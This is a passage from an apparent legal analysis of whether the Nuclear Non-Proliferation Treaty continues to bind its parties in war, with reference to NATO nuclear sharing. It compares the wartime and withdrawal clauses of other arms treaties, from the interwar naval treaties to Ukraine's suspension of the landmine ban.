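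The annex lists twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue in war, at least in part. They include treaties on the law of war, boundaries, human rights and the environment. Arms control is not on the list, though this proves little because the Commission called the list purely indicative. However, some of the older practice in the commentary suggests that arms treaties may not survive war. In 1929 the US Supreme Court said that war generally annuls treaties of alliance and others "having a political character". In 1948 the State Department's legal adviser wrote that "non-political multilateral treaties" had survived the Second World War, but a treaty about nuclear weapons is hard to describe as non-political.

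Even where a treaty is open to suspension, Article 9 requires a state that wants to suspend it to notify the other parties or the treaty's depositary. The other parties may object within a "reasonable time". If one does, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement, and the question stays open until they reach one. A government that is losing a war seems unlikely to wait for this.

The Commission made more allowance for self-defence. Under Article 14, a state defending itself or an ally in accordance with the UN Charter may suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, "insofar as that operation is incompatible with the exercise of that right". Otherwise an aggressor could break the ban on using force and then demand that its victim observe every other treaty. The state may only suspend the treaty, which is meant to resume later, and it may not override treaties designed for wartime, such as the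 Geneva Conventions. The Commission was thinking mainly of treaties between attacker and victim, though it did not exclude treaties with third states.

Article 15, the counterpart for aggressors, bars a state from escaping a treaty because of a war it started if it would benefit from doing so. The rule has a weakness, since an attacker will usually deny being the aggressor. The commentary leaves the final decision to the Security Council and acknowledges that the matter stays "in limbo" until the Council decides. If the attacker is a permanent member, it can veto a decision, so the matter may never be settled.

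The general law therefore gives a victim of aggression something like a wartime escape clause, but its test and timetable are uncertain. Other parties may also reject the victim's claim, as they did when Ukraine suspended the landmine ban. The Commission noted that drafters rarely state in the text what should happen to a treaty in war, and called doing so "a practice worth encouraging".

### The NPT under the general rules

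Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, separately examines four parts of nuclear sharing: stationing bombs in allied countries, training allied crews, planning together, and handing over the bombs in war. She finds the treaty too ambiguous to determine whether it permits the first three, because words such as "transfer" and "control" have several ordinary meanings. She considers only the handover settled, and in her view the treaty continues to apply in war and forbids it.

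She starts from the text, where only the preamble mentions war and nothing suggests that war ends the treaty. She then turns to Article X, which lets a party withdraw when extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. The treaty must therefore still be in force when those events occur, and each party has to decide for itself whether to leave. A defender of the American reading could answer that a treaty may have both a withdrawal clause and an unwritten exception for war. That is possible, but the exception would defeat much of the clause's purpose, because a state at war could skip the notice and explanation that Article X requires.

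Fisher's argument from the preamble, that the treaty would have failed in its purpose once war came, is no stronger. A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty's articles, but the Vienna Convention does not list failure to achieve a purpose as a ground for ending a treaty. The purpose of limiting how many governments can fire nuclear weapons would also have remained after war began, and if anything would have become more urgent.

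Even if the text were inconclusive, the Commission's outside factors would mostly favour continuity, because the NPT has 191 parties and most of them would be neutral in almost any war. The scale of the war is the factor that could help the United States. A general war between East and West, which the administration told senators it had in mind, would be about as extensive and intense as a conflict can be. But even this would only allow a state to suspend the treaty if it gave notice.

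Self-defence gives the United States a better argument than its own declaration. If another state invaded a NATO country, the United States and its ally could invoke Article 14 to suspend the ban on transfers, so that an allied pilot could drop an American bomb. But they would have to explain why the ban was incompatible with defending themselves when an American pilot could drop the same bomb. They would also be suspending a duty they owed mostly to countries not involved in the war.

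The declaration went much further than this. It would release every party, including aggressors, from the whole treaty, possibly before any fighting began. No general rule goes that far, so the exception could be valid only if the other parties had accepted it.

### Did the other parties accept the exception?

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. A word can have a special meaning if the parties intended it to. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty, and any later practice that shows such agreement. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the negotiating history to confirm the result, or to find the meaning if it is still unclear.

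Colangelo uses these rules to defend nuclear sharing. He argues that the Soviet Union knew of the arrangements and of the American reading of the NPT, and that a state's public silence can amount to acceptance. He also argues that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit. He therefore concludes that "transfer" and "control" have a special meaning in the NPT that excludes the NATO arrangements.

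This argument is respectable for peacetime, but it does not apply in war. The American answer of April 1967 implies that a transfer would take place after a decision to go to war. A special meaning of "transfer" cannot then help the United States, which needs the treaty to have lapsed. Colangelo says little about the lapse. He raises the possibility that an allied pilot who drops the bomb would have "ultimate control" over it, and he ends by arguing that Russia would violate the NPT if it gave Belarus control of nuclear weapons without keeping the final authority. The principle that what is not prohibited is permitted covers aircraft and joint planning, which the treaty does not mention, but not the transfer of a bomb, which Article I expressly prohibits.

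Hood's evidence of Soviet agreement is also weaker than it looks. He describes Russia as admitting that it was not enthusiastic about some American interpretations but had agreed that "those things which were not prohibited were permitted". His source is a State Department telegram of 18 January 1967, which appears to be the one reporting Foster's conversation with West German diplomats. If so, the admission is an American's account of what the Soviets had said. Four months later, Roshchin told Foster that unilateral interpretations would not bind his government. In an April 1968 letter to the Secretary of Defense, which Hood quotes, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach wrote that he had no sign the Soviets would contradict the American interpretations in public, but that this did not mean "that they will necessarily agree with them".

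Hood nevertheless thinks one can argue that the Soviets acquiesced. Silence binds a state if the circumstances called for an objection, and a government that knew of the American reading and rejected it had every reason to object. Roshchin did object, but only in private. It is still open to argument whether a private objection is enough to prevent acquiescence when the state then stays silent in public for decades.

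Colangelo gives the most weight to the views of the two principal negotiators, but Soviet acquiescence in the American reading would not have bound Sweden. Hood replies that negotiating material counts only if it shows an understanding shared by all the negotiating states, and she finds no sign that the full ENDC ever discussed the American reading. In 1999 a Swedish diplomat confirmed that his country, a member of the committee, had signed without knowing of it. By the time the administration made it public, 56 states had signed. Hood also cites the Czechoslovak delegate, who said in August 1967 that the two articles left "no loop-holes", but this is weaker evidence because a Soviet ally would have praised the joint draft whether or not it knew of the American reading.

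This objection seems to me stronger than the usual reply, which is that most governments ratified the treaty, and so became bound by it, only after the Senate hearings. A government does not normally have to follow another country's parliamentary hearings and protest at what it reads there. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice did rely on papers that an American administration had sent to the Senate, but that treaty had only two parties and both of them cited the papers.

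The United States could have presented its reading formally to the other states as a reservation. A reservation is a statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state joining a treaty seeks to exclude or modify the legal effect of some provisions for itself. Under the Vienna Convention, the state must communicate it in writing to the others, which then normally have twelve months to object. American officials could reply that they were only interpreting the treaty, which is plausible for the answers about aircraft and consultation. But a statement that the entire treaty stops applying at a certain moment looks much more like a modification.

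A less formal document can also count as part of a treaty's context if the other parties accept it as "an instrument related to the treaty". Rusk ruled this out by telling the Soviets that the answers were not a formal instrument.

Finally, critics object that the trigger is undefined. The phrase "extraordinary events" in Article X is no more precise, but Article X lets each party decide for itself whether the condition is met and requires it to explain the decision to the others. Under the American declaration, two allies could disagree about whether the treaty was still in force without either being clearly wrong.

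### "Under any circumstances": the 1985 conference

The parties have met about every five years to review the treaty. A final document they adopt by consensus can count as a later agreement about what the treaty means, but only if it shows that they agree on that meaning.

The first conference, in 1975, declared that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II. Both superpowers openly kept nuclear weapons in allied countries at the time, which suggests that most governments did not regard stationing as a violation. The declaration has no bearing on a wartime handover, because none had taken place.

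In 1985 the conference agreed that strict observance of the two articles was central to the shared objective of "preventing under any circumstances the further proliferation of nuclear weapons". Hood reads this as confirming that the articles apply in war as well as peace, and regards it as the only point about sharing on which the parties have ever agreed. Peru had raised the issue of wartime transfer during the debate, complaining that nuclear states kept weapons in other countries, in some cases with the "declared intention" of transferring control over them in an armed conflict.

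Still, I think Hood makes too much of the phrase "under any circumstances". Grammatically, it describes the objective of preventing proliferation, not how long the duties last. The NATO countries joined the consensus without changing their plans, and it would be odd if they had renounced those plans in a subordinate phrase without anyone remarking on it. Hood also writes that the phrase reinforces an idea "agreed during the drafting of the Treaty", but her own survey of the committee's records found no discussion of wartime transfers after the joint draft appeared, and no agreement about them. Her conclusion doesn't depend on such an agreement, because a treaty that doesn't mention whether it applies in war continues by default. The 1985 text gives her conclusion some support, but lawyers for NATO governments can reasonably dispute how much.

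Objections became more frequent in the 1990s. In 1997, at the first preparatory meeting for the 2000 conference, South Africa, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, complained that NATO's expansion would bring more non-nuclear states into nuclear training and planning. The debate in 2000 was short, according to Colangelo, and the final document only reaffirmed the two articles. In 2005 the movement, which includes more than half of the treaty's parties, said that nuclear states must refrain from sharing for military purposes "under any kind of security arrangements". By 2022 it was calling sharing a "clear violation" and demanding an end to it "under any circumstances". These statements cannot change the treaty without the NATO countries' agreement, but they make it hard to argue that the parties have come to accept the American reading.

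### Russia's accusation and the weapons in Belarus

For decades Moscow did not treat nuclear sharing as a violation of the NPT. But at the 2015 Review Conference, the Russian delegation said that NATO violated both articles when soldiers from non-nuclear countries trained to use nuclear weapons and took part in planning. In 2019 a Russian working paper called the practice directly contrary to "the spirit and letter" of the treaty.

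Russia watched the stationing and training for forty-five years before it objected in 2015, and that long silence counts against it on both. The silence is weaker evidence about war. Later practice means what states do under a treaty, and no allied pilot has ever taken off with an American bomb in a war, so Russia has never had an actual transfer to protest against. The 2015 accusation was about peacetime activities, which the wartime exception would not cover. The exception matters to them indirectly, because whether the treaty lapses in war determines whether the crews are training for a lawful act or a violation.

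In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, which has none of its own. Putin said the first warheads had arrived by June, and Belarusian President Lukashenko said in December that the deliveries were complete. Putin justified the move by pointing out that the United States had done the same for decades, and said Russia would not violate its obligations. Colangelo compares Russia's position to a pendulum that swung from acceptance to rejection and partway back. In his view, the American and Russian arrangements are either both legal or both illegal.

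The comparison weakens Russia's complaint about NATO, but it doesn't show that Russia accepts that the treaty lapses in wartime. In the statements Colangelo collects, Russian officials maintain that the weapons remain fully under Russian control, and the foreign ministry adds that Russia and Belarus form a "Union State" with a single territory. None of these officials argues that the treaty would stop applying, though they may eventually need to. In 2022 Putin proposed converting Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, and the analyst Nikolai Sokov observed that Belarusian pilots would then use Russian weapons in wartime, just as in NATO's arrangement. Lukashenko has claimed a veto over the weapons' use and said, "These are our weapons and we will use them."

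### The 2026 Review Conference

China has become the most insistent critic of nuclear sharing among the nuclear states. In 2022 it said that the parties had never "universally and clearly recognized" the practice, which contradicts the claim that everyone acquiesced. At the 2026 conference in New York, its foreign ministry described such arrangements as "so-called friendly nuclear proliferation" and called on nuclear states to bring home all the weapons they keep abroad. Russia also criticised NATO again in its national report, but MP-IDSA's *2026 NPT Review Conference* summarises a strategic objection, that sharing lets the United States keep nuclear weapons in places from which it could easily attack Russia. Russia has an obvious reason to prefer that argument to the legal one, because it keeps nuclear weapons in Belarus.

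NATO's defenders cited the history of the 1960s. Before the conference, Mattelaer (2026) argued that Russian and Chinese claims about nuclear sharing contradict both the historical record and the two countries' own behaviour. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the record supports NATO better on stationing weapons than on what happens in war. The practice may be spreading. Mukhatzhanova (2026) reports that in March President Macron announced a "forward deterrence" policy that would include temporarily deploying parts of France's nuclear air force to allied countries.

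The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure primarily to disagreement over a paragraph on Iran's compliance with the treaty, so nuclear sharing was not the main reason.

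By then the negotiators had already given up on addressing nuclear sharing. Early drafts discussed it and included concern about possible new arrangements. The third revision only made a non-committal acknowledgment of "existing and evolving" arrangements, and the fourth dropped the subject (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The conference's president never submitted the fourth revision for adoption, so it does not represent an agreement among the parties. Even if they had adopted it, the omission would not have meant that they approved of nuclear sharing, in peace or in war. They are due to review the treaty again in 2031.

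## How have other arms treaties provided for war, and what happened?

The parties to the NPT have never settled in writing whether it applies in war, but negotiators of other treaties have often been more explicit. Two naval treaties between the world wars let a party suspend its duties when it went to war. Most nuclear treaties since the 1960s let a party withdraw when extraordinary events threaten it, whether or not there is a war. The more recent bans on landmines and nuclear weapons stop a party from leaving while it is fighting.

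The table compares the main provisions, including the escalator clauses of the naval treaties, which let parties exceed a limit in response to warship building by an outside power.

| Provision | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | Duties released | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1922, war | War affecting the party's naval defence | The party | Yes, no waiting period | All but two | When hostilities end |
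| London 1930, escalator | New warships of an outside power | The party | Yes, no waiting period | Tonnage limits on the types of ship it names | None |
| London 1936, war | War affecting the party's naval needs | The party | Prompt notice naming the duties | Any or all | On a date agreed after the war |
| London 1936, escalator | An outside power's ship over the limits | The party | Three months | Limits on ships and guns | None |
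| Geneva Protocol reservations | An enemy or its ally breaks the ban | The party | None | The ban, towards that enemy | Not stated |
| NPT, ABM Treaty and New START, withdrawal | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | The party | Three months (ABM Treaty: six) | All | None |
| Landmine ban, withdrawal | None required | The party | Six months, or until the conflict ends if later | All | None |
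| Nuclear ban treaty, withdrawal | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | The party | Twelve months, or until the conflict ends if later | All | None |

Under every provision in the table, the state that wants to be released from its obligations decides whether the trigger has occurred. None of the provisions gives that decision to a court, the other parties or the Security Council.

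### The Washington Naval Treaty

The 1922 treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The United States and Britain could each replace old battleships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches.

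Under Article XXII, a party engaged in a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defence could suspend its duties until hostilities ended, after notifying the others that the emergency required it. The other parties would then consult about changing the treaty among themselves. If they could not agree, any of them could suspend its own duties too, even while at peace. After the war, all five parties would hold a conference.

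Neutral parties needed this right because the treaty rested on ratios. Japan had accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five American tons, and it would have fallen below that ratio if it had stayed bound while the United States built without limit for a war with another country. But the right also meant that one party's war could end the limits for everybody.

Two duties still applied during a suspension. A party could not turn a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, and a party at war could not take over warships its yards were building for another country. The rule about foreign ships applied only in war, so suspending it during a war would have left it with no effect. The rule about scrapped ships removed a reason to keep old hulls for use in a war. Article XIV similarly barred peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except strengthening their decks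 to carry guns of up to six inches.

No party seems to have used Article XXII, although Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Japan instead ended the treaty under its ordinary termination clause, Article XXIII, which kept it in force until 31 December 1936 and beyond unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan's notice reached Washington on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In the US Department of State's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), the American government expressed "genuine regret" but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Finke's survey places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, which cannot be right, because the treaty took effect in August 1923 and lasted a little over thirteen years.

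It is hard to show that the war article, Article XXII, changed anything once the treaty was in force. It may mainly have made the treaty easier to sign, though even that is uncertain. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the limits followed the direction British, American and Japanese politics were already taking. From 1919 the British government planned its forces assuming it would fight no great war for ten years. A government that expected no war would probably have signed without the article, though it might have wanted a shorter treaty.

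### How the escalator clauses worked

The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. Part III, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. It had no article on war. Its drafters were more concerned that a power outside Part III, such as France or Italy, would build more ships while these three kept to their limits. Article 21 let a party that felt threatened by such building raise its own tonnage after telling the other two how much it needed and why. The other two could then make proportionate increases in the same category of ship.

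Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. According to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936), the United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons as well. Japan's limit for destroyers was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was

40,000 × (105,500 / 150,000) ≈ 28,100 tons.

Japan did not have enough old destroyers to use up this share. It announced that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines.

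Britain had named only destroyers, so Article 21 did not entitle Japan to extra submarines in response. The two Japanese figures also come to about 1,500 tons less than the share. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that a British official said his government could not see how Tokyo had reached the figures, but that the practical consequences were not very alarming. Washington suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 in its own right. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that Tokyo was prepared to do so by December. By then Britain had invoked the article again, this time for four cruisers.

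The three governments were arguing about ships they had to dispose of by 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. Without the escalator clause, Britain would have had to scrap destroyers it could lawfully have kept a day later, or break the treaty on its last day. The clause let Britain avoid both, but within seven weeks of Britain's announcement the other two governments had announced increases of their own, and Japan's was partly in a type of ship that Britain had not mentioned.

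### Escalation in 1938

The second London treaty, signed in March 1936 by Britain, its dominions, India, France and the United States, was a weaker bargain without Japan. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limits the size and guns of each ship but not total tonnage. Parties also had to give four months' notice before starting to build a ship. The treaty gave them no general right to withdraw before it expired at the end of 1942, so a party that wanted to exceed the limits needed one of the special clauses. Its wartime clause is the most detailed of those in the table, but the drafters added that none of the treaty's provisions should be a precedent for any future treaty.

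The limit on battleship guns was 14 inches, but it would rise automatically to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose.

A party had to use the escalator clause in Article 25 for larger ships. If an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, a party could tell the others how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. The parties would then consult to try to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each party could depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

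In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, giving as its reason that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to the Waikato Times' *Navy Strength* (1938). In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), a telegram that President Roosevelt had approved, Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He wanted to escalate anyway, arguing that Japan's refusal to provide information affected American security. In notes published on 1 April, Britain and the United States argued that they had to treat the reports of oversized ships as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them.

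The reports were correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November. But the same reasoning would have applied equally to a country that was hiding how little it was building.

*The Times* hoped that the three months' "breathing space" might make larger ships unnecessary, according to *Naval Expansion*, a press report from that April. It did not, but the consultations produced a new ceiling. Hull had wanted no upper limit in March, but on 30 June Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that set one at 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, told the House of Commons that this was the lowest figure they could agree on and that Britain would stay at 40,000 for now, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day. Italy acceded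 in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

Without Article 25, the United States would have had to either keep to 35,000 tons or break the treaty. Hull's telegram suggests that it would have broken the treaty. The limits might then have collapsed in Europe too, where France was still willing to keep to 35,000 tons as long as other European powers did.

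### September 1939

Article 24 let a party at war suspend any or all of its duties if it considered that the war materially affected its naval needs. The party had to notify the others promptly and specify which duties it was suspending.

Britain used the article on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany. It suspended its obligations under the treaty in a note that the US Department of State (1939) relayed. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India also suspended all of theirs. France followed on 10 September, according to the US ambassador there (Bullitt, 1939).

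The remaining parties were then supposed to consult about which obligations each might suspend, which they did only briefly. In a telegram of 21 September, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*, Hull instructed American diplomats in Paris and Rome to ask what those governments intended to do and authorised them to say that the United States already intended to suspend its obligations. On 2 October, in Hull's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* (1939), the United States suspended all of them, more than two years before it entered the war.

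Within a month, a clause written for countries at war had also released the largest neutral country from its duties. The parties never set a date for resuming those duties because the treaty expired in 1942, while they were still fighting.

Article 24 probably had little effect on what anyone built. Germany was not a party, so Britain owed its duties only to friends and neutrals, who would hardly have objected. A battleship also took three years or more to build, so even if Britain had been released on the first day of the war, it could not have put a bigger one to sea for years. Without the article, Britain would presumably have asked the other parties for their consent or simply stopped complying. The article let Britain stop complying without breaking a promise, which mattered because it needed American goodwill.

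### The Geneva Protocol's reservations

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, so the outbreak of war could hardly end the ban. Many governments instead attached reservations under which the ban would no longer bind them towards an enemy that broke it.

France set the pattern for reservations to the Geneva Protocol in 1926. According to NTI, an American research organisation, France declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards an enemy whose forces or allies failed to observe it. Israel's reservation, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1971), is broader because it also releases Israel if "groups or individuals operating from" an enemy state's territory break the ban. A militia's gas attack could therefore free Israel to use gas against the state from which the militia operates.

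In practice, these reservations turned the Protocol into a promise not to use the weapons first. The promise held fairly well in the Second World War, when the main combatants in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. The United States had not joined the Protocol, but in 1943 Roosevelt made a similar promise and threatened to retaliate if the enemy used gas. The arrangement had failed earlier in Ethiopia, where Italy used gas although it was a party to the Protocol, and the Ethiopians had no gas with which to retaliate.

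Without the reservations, some great powers might have refused to join. Those that joined would probably have retaliated anyway, since international law at the time allowed reprisals in many circumstances and the Protocol did not ban stockpiling the weapons. The threat of retaliation therefore did not depend on the reservations, though they made it more clearly lawful and perhaps more believable.

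Later treaties abandoned this approach. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention ban possession, and their parties promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaties prohibit. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) explains that this wording keeps the bans in force whatever other states do, and that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. A right to retaliate with a weapon would be worth very little to a state that may not own it. Both conventions still allow withdrawal under an extraordinary-events clause, and neither requires a state at war to delay withdrawing.

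### North Korea's two notices

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors had caught it hiding work on plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect, according to *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* by Ford, a former American official who worked on the problem. These dates fit the three months' notice in Article X; Finke's appendix mistakenly gives six. The wait seems to have helped by giving diplomats time to persuade North Korea to stay, at least formally, for almost ten more years.

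The notice period was useless the second time North Korea moved to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials had confronted the government with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but the last day of its notice in 1993. Article X of the treaty has no provision for suspending a notice or counting days already served toward a later withdrawal.

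The notice also goes to the Security Council, to give it a chance to act. Ford writes that China kept the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test, three years later. The other parties disagreed about whether North Korea had left, so at their conferences its name plate stayed behind the chair's desk, neither displayed nor thrown away.

Several governments and experts proposed ways to make leaving less attractive. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had led the agency's inspections when North Korea left, wanted the Security Council to decide in advance that any withdrawal was a threat to peace and that inspected nuclear facilities must stay under inspection afterwards. The Council passed only a non-binding resolution, in 2009, which urged suppliers to insist on permanent inspections. Ford blames this limited response on Russian and Chinese tolerance of some proliferators, and on non-aligned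 states that see restrictions on leaving as a further injustice in an unequal treaty.

Yet he would not abolish the right to withdraw. If American guarantees collapsed and Estonia, Poland or South Korea faced an overwhelming threat of invasion, he thinks it would be hard to insist that the country sacrifice itself for the treaty. He thinks no state that has left or threatened to leave has been in anything like that position.

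If the NPT had contained no withdrawal clause, North Korea would very probably still have built the bomb, since it was violating the treaty before it left. China could still have vetoed action by the UN Security Council. The main difference is that other states could have condemned the bomb as a clear violation, without a dispute over whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty.

### The ABM Treaty and New START

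The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a much more orderly way. It gave notice in December 2001, waited six months and withdrew in June 2002. President Bush cited the need for missile defences and the changes in the world since the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the right to leave.

American forces were already fighting in Afghanistan when Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A clause that released parties in any armed conflict would have freed the United States at once, although the Taliban had no missiles that could reach America. The withdrawal clause at least gave Russia six months to prepare. Without either clause, the Bush administration would probably have left anyway, arguing that the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union or that circumstances had fundamentally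 changed.

New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia announced a suspension anyway in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Inspections had already been stopped since March 2020, when the two sides paused them because of the pandemic. Russia formally exempted its sites from inspection in August 2022, and the United States declared Russia non-compliant over this in January 2023. With the suspension, Russia also stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and soon withheld its own data in return.

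Withdrawing from New START would have ended the limits on American weapons as well as Russia's own, at a time when Russia was spending heavily on a conventional war. By suspending the treaty instead, Russia could claim a legal basis for keeping inspectors out, stop sharing data and still benefit from American restraint. It also avoided the formal explanation that a withdrawal notice required. Russia would probably have suspended the treaty even if it had had no right to withdraw.

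A clause like Article 24 of the 1936 naval treaty might have changed the form of the dispute. Russia would have had to claim that the war required the suspension and list the duties it was suspending, and the United States would have had an express right to match the suspension after consultations. Both sides did roughly this without such a clause, but their treaty had no procedure for agreeing when inspections would resume.

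### Leaving the landmine ban in time

The 1997 landmine ban, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits its parties (166 in mid-2025) from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Article 20 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice. But if the party is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends, as JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025) explains.

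Under the treaty, what matters is whether a country is at war when its notice period ends, so a country that gives notice in peacetime and is invaded five months later remains bound for the whole war. This gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave early.

Five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving, saying that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that they wanted their forces free to choose their weapons. Finland announced in April that it planned to leave too.

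| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

None of the five was at war when its notice period ended, so the wartime hold never applied to them. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* adds that it may be hard to argue that customary law still binds them to the ban, since countries such as India, Israel and South Korea never accepted the ban.

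The states that decided to leave the mine ban in 2025 would probably have left even if the ban had lapsed in wartime. They could not have bought, made or stored mines until the fighting started, so they would have had none ready, and minefields help a defender most when laid before an attack. Without the rule that delays withdrawal until a war ends, they might have felt less pressure to leave then, but they would still have needed time to build up a stock.

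The nuclear ban treaty has much the same rule, with a twelve-month notice period. No party has given notice, and none has nuclear weapons, so the rule has not yet made any difference. Both treaties refer simply to an armed conflict, so the rule could keep a state from leaving even if it was only fighting rebels at home.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, unlike its neighbours, was already at war. It had joined the landmine ban in 2006, but Russia had never joined. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an advantage and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself.

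President Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June 2025 that referred to withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention on landmines. But Article 20 would have delayed a withdrawal until the end of the war, so the government chose suspension, which parliament approved on 15 July with 299 votes. According to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*, the suspension lasts until Russia's armed aggression has completely stopped. The formal notice, in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), is a single sentence that suspends the convention from 17 July "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention" without naming an article.

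Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The article requires a change that the parties did not foresee, which is hard to argue when the Mine Ban Treaty's withdrawal article mentions armed conflict.

Two lawyers from Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, concede in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that the outbreak of a war would not normally be enough to justify suspending the convention, because it was written for wars. The government therefore cites the failure of the security assurances that Ukraine received when it gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons, and what it describes as Russia's intention to exterminate Ukrainians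 as a nation. The two lawyers, writing in a personal capacity, do not say whether these grounds are sufficient.

Their account of why Ukraine preferred suspension is more persuasive. According to an explanatory note to the bill, Ukraine still shares the convention's principles and intends to comply again once the threat has gone. Ukraine cut its stock from 6.4 million mines in 2006 to 3.4 million in 2020, continuing to do so after Russia occupied some of its territory, and has promised to destroy the rest after the war.

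Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argued that Article 62 does not cover armed conflict and urged governments to say formally that the treaty allows no suspensions. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the parties that sent objections to the UN. At their meeting in December 2025, the parties affirmed that the convention's duties apply at all times, including in war, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. But the meeting cannot rule on violations, as the two Ukrainian lawyers point out, and Ukraine is unlikely to defer to it.

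Without the hold, Ukraine could have given notice along with its neighbours and left lawfully around the turn of the year. Instead it is still a party and claims that its duties are suspended, which the other parties deny. It is unclear whether this has prevented any mine-laying, since Zavorotko and Plotnikov wrote in October 2025 that there was no information about actual Ukrainian use. The difference between suspending and withdrawing may matter more after the war. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that suspends a treaty must not obstruct its resumption, so the other parties will be able to hold Ukraine to its promise to destroy the remaining mines, which they cannot do with Finland or Poland.

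## How does a release in war change compliance before the war?

Governments decide whether to comply with a treaty partly based on what they expect to happen to it. If they know that a war would release them from it, they may find it easier to join and to comply until then, or they may use peacetime to prepare for being released. Political scientists and lawyers have made good arguments for both effects, but most of these concern trade agreements and ordinary withdrawal and need some adjusting to apply to war.

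### The argument from trade

The most careful case for escape clauses is about tariffs. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. In any one year, each would do better by raising its barriers while the other keeps its promise, but if both raise them, both are worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Because the governments face it every year, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to abandon the agreement.

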